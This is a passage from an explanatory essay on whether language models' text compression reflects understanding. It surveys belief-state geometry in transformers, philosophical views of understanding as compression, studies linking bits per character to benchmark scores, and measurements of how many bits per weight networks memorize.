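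At the start and after "10", the next digit has a one-half chance of being 0. A predictor that merged these two belief states would still give the right probability for the next digit. But if that digit is 0, the following digit is certain to be 1 after "10" and has only a two-thirds chance of being 1 from the start. To predict every digit as well as possible, a predictor has to distinguish any two pasts that lead to different probabilities for any later part of the sequence. Training only on next-token prediction can therefore favour states that carry information about the distant future.

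A recurrent network passes only a fixed-length list of numbers from one token to the next, so that list must contain this information for the network to predict optimally. The case for transformers is weaker because they can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues treated the claim about transformers as a hypothesis and tested it on two artificial sources.

The first source has three hidden states, so we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points that an optimal predictor can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the source's output and recorded 64 activations from its final layer at each position. They used linear regression to find the plane in these activations that best matched the belief states. Projected onto that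 plane, the activations closely reproduced the fractal.

Regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern by chance, so the researchers fitted it to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, where the fractal appeared again. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal developed gradually during training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved.

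The second source produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could not recover the belief states from any single layer, but they could from all layers together. The network kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. Differences between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distance between their representations, while differences in next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31%.

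This is evidence about activations, which none of the theorems provide, and it supports the third conclusion for these small networks. Keenan Pepper has found the same geometry in recurrent networks, so it doesn't depend on the transformer design. The evidence does not show that the format is necessary. Rick Goldstein hand-set a transformer's weights to solve the second task perfectly, and its belief states don't lie on a flat slice. The evidence also doesn't establish the fourth conclusion, that the system runs a particular algorithm, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these representations to update its beliefs by the rule above.

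The sources in these experiments had at most five hidden states and three tokens. For ordinary language, a belief state would contain more probabilities than a layer has activations, so a model could hold it only in compressed form. The theory describes optimal predictors and doesn't determine which distinctions an imperfect one would lose. Its prediction is clearer for board games such as Othello, where the position on the board determines which moves can follow, so the belief state is the position.

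### Equal likelihood, different behaviour

Predicting a source perfectly doesn't determine how a model behaves on inputs that the source never produces. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) return to strings of a's followed by equally many b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the training or test data, and how a model continues it doesn't affect the likelihood the model assigns to that data. One perfect predictor might add two b's to make the numbers equal, while another adds a hundred.

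Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on these strings and gave them eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule. Over 20 training runs, an average of 43.7% of completions made the numbers equal. They then trained two more models, adding examples designed to encourage this behaviour in one and discourage it in the other. Both reached the same test loss as the original model but obeyed the rule at very different rates. The loss can't explain the 43.7%, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to the tendencies of the architecture and the training method.

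The Myhill–Nerode classes help explain why theory doesn't settle this case. A string with too few b's, such as "aab", can still become correct, but once an a has followed a b, no continuation can make the string correct. All strings that have broken the second rule therefore belong to a single class, and the smallest correct machine would stop counting when it reached that class. A network that still compares the numbers of a's and b's after that point keeps a distinction that its task doesn't require. We therefore can't use theorems about necessary states to work out how much structure a network has beyond the minimum, and that extra structure may determine how it treats unfamiliar inputs.

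Inputs that are merely rare cause a similar problem. Reizinger and colleagues consider in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with an idealized predictor that provably has this ability. For any margin, however small, they construct a second predictor whose likelihood is lower by at most that margin, but which answers long prompts of this kind incorrectly. Such prompts are so improbable in the training data that failing on them barely lowers the likelihood.

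Two networks can also give identical answers to every possible prompt and still have different weights. If a developer then trains both on the same new data, one may learn much faster than the other, and no test of their answers before that training could have revealed the difference.

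## The view that understanding is compression

The theorems so far concern exactly defined tasks. Several computer scientists and philosophers hold the broader view that understanding something is the same as compressing it. If they are right, we could measure a language model's understanding in bits, and a model that compresses text very well must understand what the text is about. Others accept only that understanding and compression usually occur together.

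### Short theories

Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, argues that "comprehension is compression", starting from an observation that Leibniz made in 1686. Any finite set of points, even points scattered at random, fits some equation, so the existence of an equation doesn't show that the points obey a law. If the points are random, however, the equation will be extremely complicated. Chaitin makes this precise by treating a theory as a program that calculates the facts, and measuring its length in bits. A program as long as the facts can always just print them, which explains nothing, so a theory succeeds to the extent that it is shorter than the facts.

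Chaitin says that people understood things before there were computers but couldn't measure how well. In an earlier lecture, *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), he says he doesn't mind how long a theory takes to produce its predictions. *Compression is Comprehension* (Zenil, 2019) also defends the view that understanding is compression, on the grounds that a better model explains more with less.

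This is a plausible account of what makes one theory better than another, but it leaves out the person who holds the theory. Someone can recite Newton's laws without being able to work anything out from them. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld therefore includes the ability to use what one has stored. In *Understanding as Compression* (2019), he proposes that one person understands something better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation.

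He gives the example of a fellow graduate student who memorized a long logic proof word for word to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step in the middle, he could not have continued. An experienced logician memorizes less. She remembers the outline, the rules of the system and some general methods, and rebuilds the proof from them. She can also use the same rules and methods to produce other proofs.

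Wilkenfeld admits that not every shortcut seems to improve understanding. If a proof contains runs of similar symbols, a rule for those runs would shorten it without making it clearer. He answers that his definition is about people, who would rarely store a proof that way, although it would be "a fine way for a computer to encode a proof". This defence works only for people, because a language model has room for a huge number of such rules. A model's ability to compress text therefore doesn't show that it meets the standard Wilkenfeld had in mind.

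Suppose that 22 measurements roughly follow a quadratic curve, but a tenth-degree polynomial takes fewer bits to write down than the quadratic together with its 22 errors. Wilkenfeld accepts the awkward consequence that the polynomial then gives a better understanding of those measurements, though not of how they fit into the wider world. So whether a compression amounts to understanding depends on which data we count.

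### Compression as a measure of intelligence

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter applies the idea to machines. He funds a prize for compressing a particular gigabyte of Wikipedia, and explains why in the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. He describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent has to predict its environment to act well in it, and better compression means better prediction. In his account, intelligence therefore requires both compression and choosing actions that serve the agent's goals. The contest counts the size of the program as well as the compressed file, since otherwise an entrant could hide the text in the program.

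Hutter illustrates the link between understanding and compression with a passage about web documents with twelve words removed. A reader who knows no English could fill two of the gaps with "HTML" and "XML", because those words appear before "documents" earlier in the passage. Someone who knows English can supply "represented", and someone who can count can put "two" before a list of two types. Only a reader who knows the subject will guess that the language missing before HTML and XML is SGML. The more a reader understands, the more words we can delete without losing anything. Hutter concludes that a program that restores text as well as a human does should count as understanding the text equally well.

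*Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* goes further and argues that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test. But Block's table would also compress conversation ideally if it listed the right probability for each reply. It would fail to win Hutter's prize only because of the rule about program size.

The example of the missing words supports a weaker conclusion than Hutter's. Filling some gaps takes knowledge of the subject, while filling others takes only string matching, and the size of the compressed file reflects the combined savings. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the current record as about 110 MB, or 0.88 bits per character. This is within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that the contest's organizers derive from Shannon's estimates of how well people predict text. The comparison is rough, because about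 a quarter of the file is tables, links and markup. Still, few people would conclude that the winning program, which has to run on one processor core with less than 10 GB of memory, understands Wikipedia as well as a human reader.

Hutter also considers the shortest possible description of the file. If the universe follows computable laws from a simple beginning, a program of a few kilobytes could simulate it, locate Wikipedia and print the text. By Chaitin's standard, which ignores running time, this program might be the best theory of Wikipedia. But like Block's particle-calculating computer, it would have no separate states for the topics of the articles.

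The computer scientist Eric Baum summed up his book *What Is Thought?* in a sentence quoted by Palermo (2020): "Semantics is equivalent to capturing and exploiting the compact structure of the world". In the abstract of a talk (NASA, *What is Thought?*, 2004), Baum describes the mind as a program produced by evolution and "all about meaning". He argued that a program can behave effectively in the world and stay compact only by reusing its code, and that the reused modules capture real concepts.

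The argument from size supports the part of this claim about reuse. The part about concepts needs another premise, because a program can also save space with modules that capture other things, such as common spellings or the layout of a web page.

### From text to the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supplies such a premise. Queloz and Beckmann quote him as calling text a "projection of the world". His argument runs roughly as follows:

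1. Training a network to predict the next word makes it compress its training text.
2. What people write depends on facts about the world, including what they know and want.
3. A network that ignores those facts will miss regularities that it could have used to predict the text.
4. So a network that predicts well enough must have extracted those facts.

Sutskever gives the example of a detective story that is about to reveal the murderer. To predict the name reliably, a network has to work out who was lying and who had a motive, rather than guess "the butler" because butlers often turn out to be guilty.

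Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, has argued in interviews that a network can't predict the next word well without understanding the sentence. He also argues that a network has far too few connections to store every fact separately, so it has to find what different facts have in common. He has described asking GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, and it answered that both involve a chain reaction. A network that stores the idea of a chain reaction once can use it for both.

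The weak point is the phrase "well enough". Suppose the detective story has 100,000 tokens and a model needs 3 bits for each, or 300,000 bits in all. If there are eight equally likely suspects, encoding the murderer's name takes 3 bits, so solving the mystery would save only one part in 100,000. A network could therefore come very close to the best possible loss without solving any mysteries. Training puts more pressure on a network to model facts that often affect the wording, such as which characters are in the room, because keeping track of them saves bits each time.

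A projection also loses information. Conklin's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* describes the internet as a biased sample of human language, which is itself a partial record of what people know. A network can't recover a fact that left no trace in the text. Hutter is more optimistic, arguing that written descriptions of scenes contain enough information to work out spatial relations. He cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that a person can learn a great deal through language.

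Even when the argument succeeds, it establishes less than Sutskever claims. Beckmann and Queloz accept that efficient compression requires a network's internal variables to correlate with those of the process that produced the data, but they deny that correlation is enough for representation. Yetman makes the same distinction with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink for a person looking for a street, because they don't use that information to find their way. To show that an internal state represents a variable, we have to show that the network uses the information the state carries about that variable.

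### A zip file, a stenographer and one logical symbol

If understanding were the same as compression, anything that compresses a record would understand what the record is about. Queloz and Beckmann test this on three cases.

One objection to this view is that a zip program can shorten a text about planets without understanding anything about planets. Defenders of the view reply that the program still exploits some structure, such as repeated strings. Its method amounts to crude prediction of which characters come next, without any predictions about the subject of the text.

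The problem is clearer in the stenographer's case, because she and Kepler start from the same data, which Tycho Brahe collected over two decades. She abbreviates terms that recur in Tycho's catalogue, while Kepler uses three laws: each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets further from the sun take longer to go round. With these laws and a few numbers for Venus, such as the size of its orbit and how far the orbit departs from a circle, one can calculate where Venus was on each night.

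The shorthand would also work on another catalogue in the same notation, but it can't predict where Venus will be next month. Kepler's laws can, and they would still work if Brahe had used a different notation. Newton's laws also cover comets, moons and tides, so they give the shortest description of data that include all of these.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is "promiscuous", meaning that the same data can be short to describe for quite different reasons. A column of sums shows how much compression can come from shallow regularities. Suppose each line contains two ten-digit numbers, a plus sign, an equals sign, an eleven-digit answer (with a leading zero if necessary), and an end-of-line character. Each line is then 34 characters long, or 272 bits at 8 bits per character.

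| What the compressor exploits | Bits per line |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 272 |
| The fixed layout and the fact that there are only ten digits | 103 |
| The layout, the ten digits and the rules of addition | 66 |

A compressor that can't add still achieves about four-fifths of the possible saving, so someone who saw only the file sizes might think that it had nearly mastered addition. A program can compress ordinary text at more levels, by exploiting how often words occur together, the grammar of English, or facts about the things the text describes.

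Ranking these by how close they come to the physical world would be too simple. Queloz and Beckmann point out that English grammar is a deep and useful structure even though it belongs to the language and not to the world. Their third case is a similar example from logic. The Sheffer stroke is a symbol that means "not both", and a logician can define "and", "or", "not" and "if" using it alone. In 1917 Jean Nicod reduced the axioms for these connectives to a single formula with the stroke as its only connective. In 1993 the philosopher Paul Humphreys objected that such a system is more unified than the usual one but harder to understand.

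The trouble is that a short list of symbols makes everything else longer. "A or B" becomes

(A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)

which takes seven symbols instead of three, not counting brackets. "A if and only if B" takes 23. Queloz and Beckmann therefore regard the stroke as a false economy for everyday reasoning, because the description of the data grows by more than the model shrinks. One can check this by counting. Writing down a definition of "or" takes about 11 symbols and saves four each time someone uses the word, so the definition pays for itself after three uses. The shortest description of a long book of logic would bring the usual connectives back. For someone studying logic itself, though, the discovery that one symbol is enough is a real advance.

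Wilkenfeld had answered Humphreys differently, arguing that most people could use the system only by memorizing it, so for them it isn't compression. His answer depends on human limits, whereas counting symbols gives the same result for a person or a machine.

### Compression as a consequence

Queloz and Beckmann argue that understanding causes compression but isn't identical with it. They begin by asking why people need the concept of understanding. We often have to decide whom to trust and learn from, and we seldom see enough of someone's work to know whether she will cope with new cases. So we ask her to explain a principle, say what would happen if something were different, or solve a hard problem. We learn more from a few such questions than from a long record of routine successes. On this view, the concept gives us a quick way to find people who will stay competent when conditions change.

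When we look for understanding, they propose, we are looking for a mental model whose parts are related in ways similar to the parts of the thing it models. A new driver may know only that she should pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic knows that the radiator cools a fluid, that the fluid circulates to cool the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can stop it from circulating, so he can predict which repair will work. By their definition, a system understands a domain if and only if it has a model that is sensitive to the domain's structure and helps it predict and compress data from that domain. They call compression the "shadow" of understanding. It follows from prediction because a system doesn't need to store what it can predict.

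The definition doesn't require the model to consist of explicit statements. A chess grandmaster who recognizes a strong position without being able to say why may still have a model of the game.

Their formula for the choice of a model M, given data D, is to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(D|M) + λL(M)

L(M) is the length of the model in bits, and L(D|M) is the length of the data in bits given the model. Setting λ = 1 gives the minimum description length principle. A larger λ puts more weight on simplicity, which might suit a physicist looking for a unifying law, while a smaller λ allows more detail, which might suit an ethnographer studying a particular culture. The data that matter are future data, but a learner has only past data to use.

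The choice of λ has consequences that they don't discuss. Suppose that an exact procedure takes 2,000 bits and leaves no errors, and that a heuristic takes 500 bits but needs another 1,000 bits to correct its mistakes on the past data. With λ = 1/2, the weighted total is 1,000 for the exact procedure and 1,250 for the heuristic. But if the learner builds the corrections into the heuristic, the model takes 1,500 bits and the weighted total falls to 750. Whenever λ is below 1, storing the exceptions in the model gives a lower total than leaving them outside, so the learner does best by memorizing all of its past data.

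The Hutter Prize makes this point about a penalty of half the model's length, and adds that a penalty of twice the length favours Solomonoff's universal predictor, which contains no specific knowledge of the data. Hutter accepts other penalties only if something else restricts the available models. The formula doesn't have this problem when D stands for future data, because memorized corrections don't help predict it. So a λ below 1 can allow for complicated domains only if something other than the formula prevents memorization.

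According to Queloz and Beckmann, four pressures shape human understanding. People need models that predict well, that fit in memory and are easy to think with, that they can demonstrate quickly to others, and that they can teach. The first pressure reduces L(D|M), and the others mainly reduce L(M). Different combinations of these pressures produce four kinds of understanding.

| | The model is simple | The model is complex |
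|---|---|---|
| It predicts well | Elegant (Newton's laws) | Opaque (large neural networks, detailed climate models) |
| It predicts less well | Schematic (a historian's explanation of a war) | Nascent (Brahe's records) |

Opaque understanding arises when a system only has to predict accurately and never has to explain itself or teach anyone. This matters for the argument from size because it is a reason not to expect one short procedure inside a language model. A model with 70 billion weights has room for an enormous number of special rules, and it might track the relevant variables through so many interacting rules that no one could write them on a page.

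We can't tell from the table alone whether a system understands. A program that uses many shallow regularities may also be complex and predict familiar text well. The definition excludes such a program if its model isn't sensitive to the structure of the domain, but we can't determine whether it is from the program's size and accuracy. Queloz and Beckmann agree that we can't infer understanding from predictive success alone and need to ask which structure the system has picked up.

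They do list some signs that we can test from outside, such as handling counterfactual questions and making systematic mistakes. These mistakes are informative but can't settle the question. If a network ignores distant carries when adding, its mistakes show that it has a rule and roughly what the rule leaves out, but not whether it works through the columns one at a time.

### The blurry JPEG

In a 2023 New Yorker essay, Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding part of the picture, and a computer fills in what is missing when it displays the file. In Chiang's comparison, ChatGPT has kept much of the web's information but lost the exact wording, so it fills the gaps with plausible text that is sometimes false. Because it answers in new words, its answers look like the work of a student who has understood the material. Chiang suggests that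 this impression may come from the loss of detail, since a program that could only quote would seem less intelligent.

Chiang agrees that understanding helps with compression. He says that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program. His evidence that GPT-3 hadn't done so was that it usually failed to add five-digit numbers. That failure doesn't show a limit on what networks can learn, since transformers with fewer than a hundred weights can now add ten-digit numbers. But his general point, that a system can reword a text with only a very shallow grasp of it, doesn't depend on arithmetic.

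Conklin replies that losing detail is how useful representations form. A lossless file works like a lookup table, he argues, because it keeps every quirk of a recording, and two slightly different recordings of the same song may have almost no bits in common. A lossy format such as MP3 drops what listeners can't hear, so recordings that sound alike end up close together. A language model has to fit trillions of tokens into billions of weights, and training preserves what helps predict the next token. Words and facts that play similar roles in prediction end up near each other, so the model can respond sensibly to a prompt it has never seen.

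The ideal, which information theorists call the information bottleneck, is to discard everything about the input except what helps to predict the target. Suppose a machine has to determine whether the number of a's in a string is divisible by three. A random string of 20 letters, each a or b, contains 20 bits. Whatever letters follow, the only information needed from those 20 is the remainder when their number of a's is divided by three, which takes about 1.6 bits. A perfect lossy compression would keep only that remainder and discard the other 18.4 bits.

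Hutter seems to disagree, writing that "lossless compression implies AI, but lossy compression doesn't". But he also notes that adding a list of corrections makes a lossy compressor lossless. A language model's weights are a lossy record of its training text, and adding an arithmetic code for each passage makes the record lossless. Chiang and Conklin are talking about what the weights keep, while Hutter is talking about the total length, including the corrections.

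So neither Chiang's comparison nor the reply to it settles whether a model has internal structure. Lossy compression forces a system to group things together, but the purpose of the compression determines how. A JPEG of a chessboard preserves how the pieces look and contains nothing about how they move, because a viewer doesn't need that from the file. A network that has to predict the next move from a written record of the game will make mistakes unless it keeps something that depends on where the pieces are.

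## Whether models that compress better perform better

If a network needs some grasp of a subject to compress text about it well, networks that compress better should answer more questions correctly. Researchers have tested this prediction on existing models, since they can measure both compression and test scores without looking inside a network.

### Bits per character and test scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The models had between 1.3 and 72 billion weights. The researchers collected recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, roughly 100 to 130 million characters of each, and calculated how many bits per character each model needed to compress this text, not counting the model's weights. They also gave the models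 12 sets of test questions and fitted straight lines to the scores plotted against bits per character. A correlation of −1 would mean that every model lay exactly on a falling line, and 0 would mean no linear trend.

| Text | Tests | Correlation | Typical error of the line (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Knowledge and common sense | −0.935 | 1.9 |
| Python code | Coding | −0.937 | 4.0 |
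| Mathematics papers | Mathematics | −0.953 | 3.1 |
| All three | All 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 |

For mathematics, they left out the three Qwen models, which had probably seen some of the test questions in training.

These correlations are strong given how much the models differ in design and training data, but they depend on matching the text being compressed to the ability being tested. The correlation was much weaker when Huang and colleagues paired mathematics tests with web pages, or knowledge tests with code. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, it strengthened from −0.890 to −0.930 when they measured compression on textbooks instead of web pages.

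Some of the agreement may come from how the tests are scored. In four of the 12 tests, a model's answer is the option it assigns the highest probability, so the test and the compression measure both depend directly on the model's probabilities. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was −0.951 for TriviaQA, a quiz in which the model writes out its answer.

Models that compress almost equally well can still get very different scores, as these pairs from the same study show.

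| Text and test | Model | Bits per character | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers; school word problems | DeepSeek, 67 billion weights | 0.430 | 56.0 |
| | Llemma, 7 billion | 0.431 | 31.7 |
| Python code; average of three coding tests | DeepSeek, 67 billion | 0.280 | 43.0 |
| | Llama 2, 70 billion | 0.287 | 30.4 |
| Web pages; average of five knowledge tests | Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.581 | 55.7 |
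| | Falcon, 40 billion | 0.593 | 58.7 |

The two models in the coding pair are about the same size. The gap between them is nearly 13 points, but the general trend would predict about two. In the last pair, the model that compresses worse gets the higher score.

### Later studies and the effect of size

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. One problem was that some models gave answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read. StarCoder2, a small model, produced 136 empty answers on one test. The researchers briefly trained every model on 4,995 extra examples, chosen to teach the format without adding new knowledge, and StarCoder2's empty answers fell to one. They also tested more programming languages and kinds of task.

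After these changes, Xuyang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score, rather than the score itself. On this curve, each reduction of 0.01 bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so models that already compress well gain the most points. They suggest that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. They chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted. The curve can't continue indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100%, and the fit was worse for individual tasks, especially repairing faulty programs.

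A larger replication supports the general trend. In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) tested 80 base models on 7,000 texts collected in July 2026. The models' ranking by compression of scientific papers and code had a correlation of −0.884 with their ranking on MMLU. Because the texts were newly published, the models are unlikely to have memorized them, although the researchers can't rule out earlier copies.

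They also found that the number of weights alone accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression. If P is the number of weights in billions, the compressed size as a percentage of the original is roughly

3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328.

This gives 8.5% for a model with one billion weights, 7.1% for eight billion and 6.5% for 30 billion. A larger network can store more facts and do more computation for each token, so size could improve both compression and test scores even if neither affected the other.

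Compression also involves more than one ability. After removing the general trend across models, Tan and colleagues found that models that did unusually well on scientific papers also tended to do unusually well on code (a correlation of 0.838). The same held for news and fiction (0.812), but there was almost no relation between code and news (−0.015). A model's skill at compressing news therefore gives little information about its programming ability beyond the general trend.

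### Compression inside the network

Bits per character depend only on a model's predictions. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, measured how much information its activations keep. They call their measure optimality:

optimality = I(Y; Z) / I(X; Z)

Z stands for the activations, X for the input text and Y for the text that follows. I(X; Z) is the number of bits of information the activations carry about X, and I(Y; Z) is the number they carry about Y. A ratio of 1 between the two means that the activations carry only information that helps to predict Y, which is the ideal of the information bottleneck.

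Early in the training of a model with seven billion weights, its activations carried more and more information about the following text. Later they lost information about the preceding text, and the ratio moved closer to 1. A model with one billion weights went through the first phase but not the second.

Across 47 finished models, the correlation between optimality and the average score on six tests was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation in scores. The amount of information about the following text had almost no correlation with the scores by itself (0.08), and optimality had almost none with how well models followed detailed instructions (0.07). The average score correlated more strongly (0.76) with how much information the activations contained about which of two answers people preferred.

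This is evidence about the inside of networks, but it is little evidence of what their states track. A network that kept a single useful bit and nothing else would have a ratio of 1. The estimates also use at most four tokens of context, because longer strings recur too rarely to measure. Conklin and colleagues conclude that most of the information in the activations is about this local context. A state that tracked which characters were in the room would depend on sentences much further back, and this method couldn't identify it.

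Keeping fewer bits can also do harm. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), which compares how language models and people organize meanings, gives the example of someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near the playground. She may remember only a big scary dog near some children. This takes less memory and is enough to decide whether to keep away, but it won't help her identify the dog's owner. How much detail she should keep therefore depends on what she will need to know later. The paper measures the amount of information and the geometry of a model's representations, and cautions that these measures don't directly capture all of human abstraction or reasoning.

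### Compressors that match strings

Some programs compress or predict text without a model of its subject. In tests by Delétang and colleagues on Wikipedia text, gzip, which works largely by finding repeated strings, saved about three-quarters as much space as the smaller Llama 2 model, not counting the model's weights. Llama 2's compressed file was still nearly three-quarters smaller than gzip's, but the file sizes don't show how much of this difference came from grammar and how much from knowledge of the subject.

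gzip can even sort documents by topic. *Less is More* (2022) describes a method that needs no training. Suppose a new football report adds 700 bytes to the compressed file when we join it to another football report, but 900 bytes when we join it to a recipe. The new report shares more strings with the football report, so the program gives it the label of its nearest neighbours.

Early results sometimes put gzip-based classification ahead of trained neural networks such as BERT. *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* (2023) corrects some over-optimistic scores, which makes gzip less competitive, mostly where there are many labelled examples. Comparing documents by the words they contain, ignoring their order, can work better than gzip. Success at sorting texts by topic is therefore weak evidence of internal structure, because a program can recognize a football report without tracking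 who scored.

*Infini-gram* (2024) takes string matching much further, with a corpus of a trillion tokens. Its predictor finds the longest string at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the corpus, and counts which tokens followed it there. If that string is the last 12 tokens, and "mat" follows it in four of its five occurrences, "mat" gets a probability of 80%. For a new ten-digit sum, the predictor could match only the last few symbols, and would predict whatever followed them elsewhere.

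This predictor is a kind of lookup table, and it is too large for the argument from size to exclude it. At two bytes per token, its corpus takes up 2 terabytes, about 14 times as much as the weights of the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the predictor with neural language models improves their predictions. Attaching a store of text to a system can therefore make the system compress better without changing how its network represents the subject.

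### What an average leaves out

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict or depend on little more than grammar and common phrases. Suppose only ten tokens in a 1,000-token passage require reasoning. Model A gives each of those ten a probability of 90% and uses 3 bits for each of the others. Model B gives each of the ten a probability of 1 in 64 but uses 2.9 bits for each of the others.

| | 990 ordinary tokens | Ten tokens that need reasoning | Total |
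|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,970 bits | 1.5 bits | 2,971.5 bits |
| Model B | 2,871 bits | 60 bits | 2,931 bits |

Model B compresses the passage better, although only model A can do the reasoning.

Perplexity is another way to state the average loss. For example, a loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 2^3, or 8. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a transformer of a certain kind predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which its perplexity is very low but its prediction is wrong.

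*Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) points out that a multiple-choice score depends on which option ranks highest, while perplexity depends on the probability the model gives each token. If the probabilities of the right and wrong answers fall from 40% and 10% to 20% and 5%, the right answer takes one more bit to encode but still ranks highest. If they change from 26% and 25% to 25% and 26%, the right answer takes only 0.06 more bits, but the model now gets the question wrong.

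Among models shrunk by rounding their weights or deleting some of them, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from 0.77 on a test of choosing sensible continuations to 0.20 on a test of yes-or-no questions. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compares several ways of shrinking models that answer questions about finance. Perplexity correctly ranked the methods by how much they harmed text classification, but not by how much they harmed answers that required numbers. Models shrunk with one method, Wanda, kept much of their ability to classify texts but lost most of their ability to give correct numerical answers.

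Average loss can help show when a model has lost a rare ability. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examines whether small models can still define rare words after their weights are severely rounded. Across nine cases, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. But perplexity also rose by 44.7% in a model whose definitions were robust, so a large rise doesn't show that a model has lost this ability.

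A more informative method is to check which words account for the saved bits. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes comparing pairs of sentences that differ in a few decisive words. If a model assigns the correct sentence lower perplexity for the right reason, most of the difference should come from those words.

### From correlation to mechanism

Two models can compress about equally well by different means. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a transformer, Qwen3 with eight billion weights, compressed text to 6.80% of its size on average, and a recurrent network, RWKV7 with seven billion, compressed it to 6.71%. On long scientific papers, RWKV7 was slightly ahead near the beginning but 0.37 percentage points behind after the first 16 kilobytes, a difference that the overall averages don't show. We would expect this if a fixed-size state loses details that a transformer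 can look up again.

A model's low loss on new text is evidence that it reuses what it has stored, regardless of how other models perform. The correlation across models adds only that models that compress better tend to score higher. They might track more of the variables that matter in a subject, or they might have memorized more facts and phrases. Huang and colleagues found strong correlations both for TriviaQA, where stored facts are often enough, and for school word problems (−0.922), which usually take several steps. Their results fit either explanation, or a mixture that varies by test. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know how much the weights can memorize and whether the test questions were new to the model.

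## How much the weights can memorize

A weight that takes up 16 bits in a file may hold fewer than 16 bits of training data, because training changes the weights in small steps and may never find the settings that would store the most. Researchers measure how much a network holds in practice by training it on data without regularities and counting the bits it has stored.

### Random strings

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measures memorization by compression. If a trained network makes a text shorter to encode, it contains information about that text. Some of this information is general, as when a network that can do arithmetic predicts the value of 2^100 without having seen it in training. The paper therefore subtracts whatever a good model of the source would have predicted.

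Measuring how much a network has memorized means subtracting what it could predict from general patterns, and for ordinary text nobody knows exactly how much that is. One experiment avoided this problem by using strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and no string helps to predict another. If a network can encode a string from its training data in only 4 bits, it must have stored the other 700.

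The experiments used networks of the GPT-2 design with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million weights. Each network trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step, on datasets of various sizes. A network's capacity is the most bits it stored from any dataset. One network with 6.86 million weights stored 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 per weight, enough for about 35,700 strings of 704 bits each. The networks memorized smaller datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total levelled off, so a network of this size could store on average only about 25 bits of each string in a dataset of a million.

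The networks' average capacity was 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of the file increased capacity by only 9%. The paper's headline figure is 3.6 bits per weight.

These figures are lower limits, because networks might store more with better training. With eight million strings, a network was trained on each one only 256 times, and by the end it had stored less than networks trained on fewer strings. Morris and colleagues expect the total would have kept rising. The figure also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method to random labels and another family of small transformers, and found only 0.78 bits per weight.

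### Facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can store. They invented people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a pronoun, all chosen at random. These details contain 47.6 bits per person. For a million people, recording which of the 160 million possible names are in use adds about 7 bits per person, so the million biographies contain about 55 million bits in total.

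Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, and none stored more than 2.3. A network with about 27 million weights could therefore hold the million biographies. Networks trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per weight, so they would need twice as many weights to hold the same biographies.

This is lower than the figure from random strings partly because the two studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count everything that helps to reproduce a string token by token. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and details, not the wording of sentences such as "She completed her education with a focus on Communications", although the network uses some of its weights to model that wording. The studies also differed in how often the networks trained on each item. With a dataset just large enough to fill it, the 6.86-million-weight network would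 have trained on each string more than 57,000 times.

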